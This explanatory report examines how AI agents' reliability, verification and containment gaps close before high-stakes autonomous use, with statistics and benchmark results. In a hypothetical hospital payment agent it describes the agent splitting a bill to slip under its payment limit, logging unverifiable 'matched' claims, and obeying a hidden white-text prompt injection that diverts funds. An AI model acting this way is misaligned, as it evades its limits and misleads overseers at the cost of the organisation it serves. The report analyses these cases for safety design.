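# From current AI agents to high-stakes autonomous deployment: which trust gaps close first and what gates them

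## Three gaps: reliability, verification and containment

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts or machines. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into four steps: the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory. It repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met. The loop makes agents useful, but it also makes their mistakes worse, because an error in one pass feeds into the next and an action may have effects that later passes can't undo.

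Agents already write software, answer customers and carry out tasks that last for hours. But few may act without a person's approval in high-stakes deployments, where one error can cause death, large financial loss or the failure of an essential service. Examples include setting drug doses, moving large sums and switching parts of a power grid. The obstacle is a trust gap, the difference between what people can show an agent does safely and what the use requires.

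### Who starts, approves, stops and undoes

An agent's autonomy depends on who may start, approve, stop and undo its actions. Different people or systems can hold these powers.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, describes six business platforms whose agents often start work when an email arrives or a database changes and run the task without human involvement.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role they leave to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for particular subtasks. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent for a consequential action. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read an activity log and shut the agent off in an emergency.

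Twenty of the 30 agents in the *AI Agent Index* have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that run autonomously have none documented. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An undocumented stop switch may still exist, but a hospital or utility can hardly base its plans on one.

*Undoing* depends on the action itself, and comes up below with staged autonomy.

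*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what an agent can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats the autonomy an agent is allowed as a separate quantity, set by how much accountability an organisation will assume for the agent. A very capable agent may therefore have less permission to act than a mediocre one whose owner accepts responsibility for its mistakes. This means that capability trends alone can't predict when organisations will let agents act autonomously.

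Different definitions also explain why papers appear to disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* puts them in the future, and one scale it describes reserves the top level for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives existing examples of its own top level, including the research agent The AI Scientist, because that level allows an off switch and a log.

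### One payment agent, three kinds of failure

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, then instructs the bank to pay. It can only pay suppliers on an approved list, up to $25,000 per invoice.

A glove supplier bills a hospital for 1,200 boxes at $8 each, but the delivery note records 1,000. The agent should pay $8,000 and query the rest, but it pays the full $9,600. This failure is part of the reliability gap, which is the shortfall in how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent does its task. A reliable agent would treat the same invoice the same way each time, cope with a smudged scan, and make its mistakes on the kinds of invoice where the hospital expects them. Al-Refai and colleagues add that reliability means failure rates compatible with the deployment's requirements, so whether an agent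 is reliable depends on what it is used for.

In a second version of the case, the delivery note is a photograph of a crumpled slip, the storekeeper has put the boxes away, and a ward has opened some of them. The agent pays $9,600 and writes "matched" in its log. The payment may well be right, but nobody in the finance office can tell. The verification gap is this shortfall in anyone's ability to establish that an agent's work or conduct is correct. A fuller log would help only if it contained evidence that someone could test. Al-Refai and colleagues warn against accounts composed afterwards that merely rationalise the outcome. The problem also arises outside hospitals with poor paperwork. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that work by agents inside the AI developer OpenAI could look complete but contain mistakes needing substantial human correction.

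In a third version, the agent does the arithmetic correctly but splits a $60,000 bill into three payments of $20,000, each under its limit. Or an invoice contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to use a new bank account, and the agent sends the money there. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Both cases fall under the containment gap, the shortfall in keeping an agent within its permitted actions, whether it errs, is manipulated or pursues another goal. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was also a containment failure.

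A wide verification gap hides the size of the reliability gap, because the hospital cannot count errors among live payments unless someone can tell which payments were wrong. The hospital can instead test the agent on old invoices whose correct amounts it knows, but the resulting error rate holds only for similar invoices, and next month's forgery may not resemble them. Part of containment, by contrast, requires no judgement about the agent. If the bank rejects every payment to a payee not on the list and every payment that would take the day's total past $100,000, and the agent cannot change either rule, the hospital cannot lose more than $100,000 in a day, however badly the agent behaves.

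### Why the same agent can be fit for refunds and unfit for dosing

A trust gap is measured against what a particular use requires, so the same agent can close it for one use but not for another. Suppose a shop uses an agent that is right 99% of the time to handle 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $40 each. The agent gets 100 of them wrong, and even if all 100 go to customers who were owed nothing, the shop loses about $4,000. If a hospital used the same agent to set 10,000 insulin doses, 100 would be wrong, and some of those could kill patients.

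The verification and containment gaps also widen. A customer who misses out on a refund complains, which is a built-in check on the agent's work, whereas a patient on a slightly wrong dose may simply seem ill. A cap of $200 per refund can apply to every customer, but a
single cap on insulin would not be safe and adequate for every patient, because a dose that one needs can be lethal for another.

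Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and concluded that trustworthiness is a single problem that the four fields describe in different vocabularies. All four lack standard tests of trustworthiness and safety guarantees that hold when conditions shift or an attacker intervenes. Monitoring during operation is rarely combined with formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), and human oversight is inadequate. But they also insist on judging an agent against each domain's own requirements. The two claims are compatible if the fields can share methods for checking agents while setting different standards for passing. A good method could then spread quickly through all four fields, even if agents were allowed to act in one of them years before another.

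### Gates

A gate is a condition that an agent, or the organisation behind it, must meet before the agent gets more autonomy.

Some gates are technical, such as a measured error rate, a working check on the output, or a limit on which accounts or machines the agent can reach. Another useful one, from safety engineering, is the operational design domain, the set of conditions within which a system should work. Under the standards that Al-Refai and colleagues draw on, designers should define that domain, detect when the system has left it, and then trigger a safe fallback. For the payment agent, the domain might be domestic invoices from known suppliers in the usual range of amounts, with everything else going to a clerk.

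Institutions can also gate deployment. A regulator may require a licence, the law may not settle who pays when the agent errs, and an insurer may not offer cover. Al-Refai and colleagues take the graded certification regimes of aviation and car safety as their model. Public acceptance matters too, and Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* that it depends on safety and accountability that people can observe.

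An institutional gate often takes a technical measurement as its input, but the decision does not always follow from the measurement. An insurer might refuse to cover an agent with an excellent test record because a thousand hospitals run the same model and could all make the same mistake on the same day. A firm can also use a poor agent for work where errors do little harm. Good test results may therefore be necessary for permission in medicine or finance without determining when it is granted.

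### Staged autonomy, and actions nobody can take back

Staged autonomy means reducing human review step by step, from approving every action, to reviewing actions afterwards, to spot checks. At the hospital, a clerk might begin by approving every payment. Later, small payments to long-standing suppliers go out without approval, and the clerk reviews them the next morning. Later still, the clerk checks one in fifty.

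*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a finer scale, though not as a universal one. It separates permission to take part in an action from freedom to carry it out alone.

| Level | What the agent may do | The payment agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only | Receives copies of invoices |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose | Drafts a payment for the clerk to make |
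| A2 | Act after human approval or equivalent outside confirmation | Pays once the clerk has agreed |
| A3 | Act alone within bounded authority | Pays listed suppliers up to $25,000 |
| A4 | Act alone and delegate bounded authority | Hands some invoices to other agents, with limits |

Cheng and colleagues describe four stages, from assisted agents to full autonomy under human governance. They argue that an agent should move up such a scale through measured improvement at every step, and that oversight should not be reduced on the basis of assumptions. Their precedent is driving, where cruise control and lane-keeping came long before driverless cars. They expect agents to reach autonomy faster than cars did because digital feedback is quicker and the physical risks are lower. That seems fair for an agent that pays invoices, but doubtful for one that sets doses, because harm can take weeks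 to appear and the risk is physical.

Staging also assumes that reviewers check what they approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals as an open question. A clerk who has approved 4,000 correct payments in a row may not read the next one closely, and from then on a clean approval record is weak evidence for giving the agent more autonomy.

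The largest step toward autonomy comes when people stop supervising the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts an agent whose actions remain supervised, interruptible and reversible with one that works to goals and constraints fixed in advance, even where its actions may be irreversible. Designers of the second kind have to get things right before the run, because no human will be there to catch what they failed to foresee.

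An action is reversible if someone can undo it without too much difficulty or loss. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reversibility is a property of the action, and depends on what the tool does and how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it. For example, nobody can cancel a drug that is already in the bloodstream. A 48-hour hold on a hospital's first payments to a new account makes them easier to recover because the hospital can cancel them during that time, whereas a finance director's signature makes no difference.

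This makes staged autonomy much safer to practise on reversible actions. If the morning review turns up a wrong payment that is still on hold, the clerk fixes it and the hospital learns something about the agent with almost no harm done. When actions are irreversible, a later review can't prevent the damage, so the evidence has to come beforehand, from tests and simulations or from a long period in which the agent recommends and people decide.

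### What the strongest agents can do at the end of 2026

The strongest agents can finish some very long tasks but still often fail on much shorter ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of these measurements, according to which models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lags behind. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. On real work the figures are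 lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those of four to eight hours. By type of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. In a test of analysts' spreadsheet work, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, by OpenAI's account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026),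 so it failed at least once on more than a third of them. Paying suppliers is much more like that test than like a week-long software project.

### The evidence on the order

Seven kinds of evidence bear on which gap closes first and what decides it. Statistical theory gives the number of failure-free cases needed to support a claim that failures are rare. Controlled tests measure how often agents fail, how well people and software catch the failures, and how agents hold up under attack, but only under conditions the testers chose. Incidents reveal containment failures outside those conditions, usually without a count of the runs in which nothing happened. The history of earlier autonomous machines shows which gates opened and after how long, but those machines differ from agents in ways that may matter. Regulated pilots, such as those for prescribing in Utah, show what proof a regulator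 accepted. Observed use shows how much autonomy people already grant, sometimes only for convenience. Forecasts supply dates, which are only as good as the assumptions behind them.

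## How much evidence a low failure rate needs

A hospital that processes 10,000 invoices a month can find out within a day whether its payment agent gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong, but it would need about 25 years to find out whether the agent gets fewer than one in a million wrong. The simple statistics behind these figures also show where a clean record can justify letting an agent act alone.

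### Targets in aviation and industry

European rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, says this means at most one per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each failure condition (each way the aircraft's systems could fail), not to the aircraft as a whole. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from a target of less than one accident caused by systems per 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could be fatal, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

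A failure rate of one in a billion is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Industrial plants often use safety integrity levels (SILs) from the standard IEC 61508. A SIL grades a safety function, such as shutting off gas when the pressure climbs, by how often it may fail dangerously. PR electronics, which makes industrial signal equipment, lists the bands as follows.

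| Level | Functions needed rarely: failures per demand | Functions in frequent or constant use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

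*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes SIL 4 differently, as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000. That is the strict end of the SIL 4 band for rarely needed functions, which a function enters once its failure probability falls below 1 in 10,000. A low enough failure probability doesn't earn a SIL by itself. ABB notes that engineers must also satisfy rules on the system's architecture and on its "systematic capability", which concerns design faults rather than worn-out parts.

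Nobody has measured a failure rate as low as the strictest of these in complex software before putting it into service. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the aviation target excluded software faults because industry guidance held that no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Certifiers asked for good development practice instead. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, though it had certified the aircraft.

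### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each case with the same probability p, and the outcome of one case has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

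p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 invoices without an error, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the agent errs on fewer than one in 1,000. The 95% means that an agent with a higher error rate would produce a clean record this long less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this agent's error rate is below one in 1,000, which also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand.

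One error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need roughly 4,700 invoices to make the same claim. An agent that only just meets the target, with an error rate of one invoice in 1,000, has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 without an error. Even an agent with a tenth of that error rate would make at least one error in about a quarter of such tests.

By the same rule, the weakest SIL 4 claim requires 30,000 failure-free demands for a rarely needed function and 300 million failure-free hours for one in constant use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but another states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

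*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to driverless cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

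A critic on a mailing list for safety engineers questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. The critic pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could, in 14 years, cover the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation is meant to inform the decision whether to allow mass operation, and a large fleet can build a record only after someone has allowed it. The critic's point is stronger for software agents, because a hospital can run thousands of copies on old invoices without letting any of them pay a bill. However, the hospital then learns only how the agents handle invoices like the old ones.

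In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

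They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes on hard inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. In these common-mode failures, a shared cause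 defeats both a system and its backup or checker. Ruling them out requires measuring the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program. An agent and a checker that are copies of the same model may also fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor with no prior opinion should give a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the assessor needs to observe a billion first or have strong evidence from another source.

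### What breaks the count for AI agents

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini worried that a small repair could introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and the only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the program for a long time again. Replacing the model inside an agent is a far bigger change, because training can alter its behaviour on cases nobody meant to affect. OpenAI has already followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a hospital that needs 25 years of invoices would probably see dozens of models replaced in that time.

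Some of the old record is surely still relevant after an update. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products, so the hospital has no principled way to decide whether to carry over 80% of its count or 20%. The safe course is to start again from zero. The hospital could instead freeze one version of the model, but it would forgo later improvements, and the vendor might withdraw that version before the count was complete.

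The assumption that trials are independent also fails. Suppose the 3,000 clean invoices came from 60 suppliers, each with its own template, and the agent either reads a template correctly every time or gets it wrong every time. The hospital then has only 60 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% of templates instead of 0.1% of invoices. Agents can also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next, so one correct answer doesn't show that the agent will get the same case right again.

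Conditions also change over time, as suppliers revise their forms and the bank updates its software. And attackers choose what to put in an invoice. If a hidden instruction diverts a payment but turns up by chance in only one invoice in 10 million, the hospital will probably never see it in testing, but a thief who discovers it can put it in every invoice. A failure rate measured on ordinary cases therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate under attack. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their reliability tests.

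Finally, checkers can count only the errors they recognise. If they notice only half of the agent's errors, a clean record supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If they always miss a certain kind of error, such as accepting a well-forged delivery note, clean cases give no evidence of how often it occurs, however many there are.

### Ways to need fewer cases

Some engineers think the pessimism goes too far. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

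Prior evidence can lower the count. Strigini argues that because nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions, the useful question is how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Conservative Bayesian methods calculate this from only a few of the assessor's prior beliefs, using the least favourable case consistent with them.

Suppose the hospital needs 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million cases, and earlier evidence has already made it 90% confident that the true rate is at most one in 10 million. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% sits just above one in a million, where a clean record is least able to rule it out. The hospital then needs about 830,000 clean cases instead of 3 million. If its prior confidence is only 50%, it needs about 3.3 million. The reduction therefore depends on a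 strong prior belief, which must be justified by something other than the count of clean cases, and Strigini accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

A team's record of successful systems is limited evidence that the next one will meet its target. For an assessor with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. If a team's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, that probability is 11/12. This leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new system misses its target, even assuming that it resembles the old ones.

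Simulation can supply cases much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could show in about 16 months that the system meets even their aviation target. Many agents make decisions slowly enough, but a test of an agent usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and testers still have to establish whether each answer was right. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main limit then becomes doubt about whether the simulation is faithful and the answer key is correct.

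Near misses are another source of data because they happen more often than disasters. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that driverless cars match the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes, it takes 1.6 million miles without a crash, which 100 cars could cover in a month. Estimating deaths from crashes, however, requires knowing how many crashes occur for each death. The ratio was about 174 to one for American drivers, but it may differ for driverless cars, which could avoid most minor crashes and still kill as many people.

 

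Engineers can also design the whole system to depend less on the agent's reliability. *Design for Validation* recommends that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar idea in British nuclear guidance, which never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

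Suppose the payment agent attempts a disastrous payment at most once in 1,000 cases, and the bank's limit fails to block such a payment at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, a disaster gets through at most once in 10 million cases. The hospital can support the two figures with 3,000 and 30,000 clean trials, though with slightly less confidence in both together than in either alone. Testing the combination directly would take 30 million. Independence is more plausible here than between two language models, because the bank applies its limit without reading the invoice. The assumption would still fail if the agent split large bills to stay under a limit on single payments.

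### When dropping review pays

How low the failure rate must be depends on what an error costs. Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, L the loss from one error and p the agent's error rate. Without review, the expected loss per case is pL. Dropping review saves money when pL is less than c, so the break-even error rate is

p* = c/L

By the rule of three, it takes about 3/p* = 3L/c cases without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is below p*. The table uses a review cost of $5 and 10,000 cases a month.

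| Loss per error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time needed | Cost of reviewing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 300 | 1 day | $1,500 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months | $150,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years | $15 million |

The last column is always three times the loss from one error (L), because reviewing 3L/c cases at a cost of c each comes to 3L. Cheaper review lowers the error rate at which dropping review saves money, so the evidence requires more cases and takes longer to collect, but its total cost stays the same.

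The formula assumes that review catches every error. If reviewers catch only a share s of errors, review saves spL per case and the break-even error rate rises to c/(sL). If they miss half the errors, for example, the break-even rate doubles. The firm should then drop review at a higher error rate because review prevents less loss, even though the agent is no safer.

It also assumes that only the expected loss matters. A firm with $5 million in capital can't treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it as a $5 expense, and few people would accept treating the risk of a patient's death that way. L must also include the losses from every repetition of an error before someone notices it. An agent that overpays one supplier by $500 a day for a month has cost the hospital about $15,000, unless the hospital recovers the money.

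### Which decisions can earn trust from data

Frequent, low-stakes and reversible decisions can pass this test on data alone. Frequent decisions provide more cases, and fewer cases are needed when each error does little harm. Reversibility reduces the harm further if someone discovers the error in time. A shop can learn enough about small refunds in days, before the next model update makes it start again. An agent that restores a power grid after a blackout might face a handful of real cases in a decade, any of which could go disastrously wrong. Permission for such an agent has to rest on simulation, independent safeguards and the judgement of whoever accepts the risk.

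When human review can stop varies within each industry as well as between industries. A hospital could stop reviewing small invoices years before it stopped reviewing insulin doses, even if the same model handled both.

Containing losses first can also make reliability provable. If an error by the payment agent could cost $5 million, the hospital needs 3 million clean cases. If the bank caps the total loss from any error at $25,000, the break-even rate rises to one in 5,000, and the hospital needs only 15,000 clean cases, or six weeks of invoices. A cap can't shorten a dosing agent's trial this way, because no single limit on insulin suits every patient.

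## What controlled tests show about agent reliability

Even with its losses capped, the payment agent must get fewer than one invoice in 5,000 wrong before the hospital can drop review. When Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton tested 15 agents, the most accurate one failed on one task in five. The test tasks are harder than matching an invoice to a delivery note, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The tests also measured things that matter for invoices, such as whether an agent that gets a case right once gets it right again.

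### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and split them into twelve metrics. They scored each metric from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
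| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and computing effort are |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | How much survives when someone rewords the instructions |
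| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

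The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles an airline's customer service, issuing refunds and changing bookings for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

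Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each instruction five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still listed the same 15 in late November. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or anything released after it.

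### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team suggests that τ-bench's narrow set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier.

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds five times out of five, or fails all five times, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. On the tracker, average scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had reported a range of 30% to 75%, using a formula that gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed. They corrected the formula after readers pointed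 out the mistake.

Consistent failure counts as consistency, so the least accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, still scores 0.80 for consistency. Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The scores may overstate the agents' consistency, because the team set the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero wherever the model allowed it.

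Most agents handled tool failures well. Rewording the instructions hurt them more, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different web search. This is a problem for any service that takes instructions from patients or customers, who won't phrase requests the way the testers did.

Rule violations fell sharply in the newest models. On the tracker, the least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks and the most accurate in about 1%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench for every model, which is a particular concern for the payment agent. The low rates are also based on few cases. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 26 independent tasks is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 11%, and repeat runs of the same tasks may add little evidence.

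### Calibration improved, but agents still can't pick out their errors

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that gets 70% of invoices right and reports 70% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use those scores to decide which ones to check.

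For staged autonomy, discrimination is the more useful of the two. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong, and the clerk has time to check only the 500 it is least confident about. The clerk will find about five of the errors if the agent's confidence is unrelated to them, and all 100 if the agent is always least confident where it is wrong.

Calibration has improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, discarding the answers a model was least sure of raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random for most models, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Averaged over both benchmarks, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54.

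The test can be criticised for relying on what agents report about themselves. The team replies that customers of the leading models can't see the models' internal signals, that training a separate predictor takes labelled data, and that using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay. That is a fair defence of the test as a picture of ordinary use. But a hospital could do better by running the agent twice on each invoice and sending any disagreements to a clerk. This would catch invoices on which the agent's answers vary, but not those it gets wrong every time.

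### Succeeding every time

The usual measure for repeated success is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So the agent has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. Its pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is almost 100% at k = 8. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep the one that works. A hospital pays each invoice once and has to live with the result, so pass^k fits its situation much better.

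The 43% figure assumes that runs are independent. If the agent always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the other 10%, its average pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents are somewhere in between. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs. In 83% of the sets of runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. A hospital's agent may repeat the same error month after month until the hospital identifies those tasks and sends them to a clerk.

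### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons at 50% and 80% success, based on more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

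*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it fails about half the time on tasks of that length. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and according to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months. But no hospital would let an agent act alone if it failed half the time.

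Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from 50% to stricter requirements. Assume that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time a task contains, perhaps because longer tasks have more steps and any step can end the attempt. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. On a task of length t, the chance of success is

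2^(−t/T₅₀)

Setting this equal to the required success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(1/q) / ln 2

The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns show how long it would take for the horizon at each success rate to reach 16 hours, given two different doubling times.

| Required success rate | Horizon | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
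|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 6 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 34 months | 66 months |

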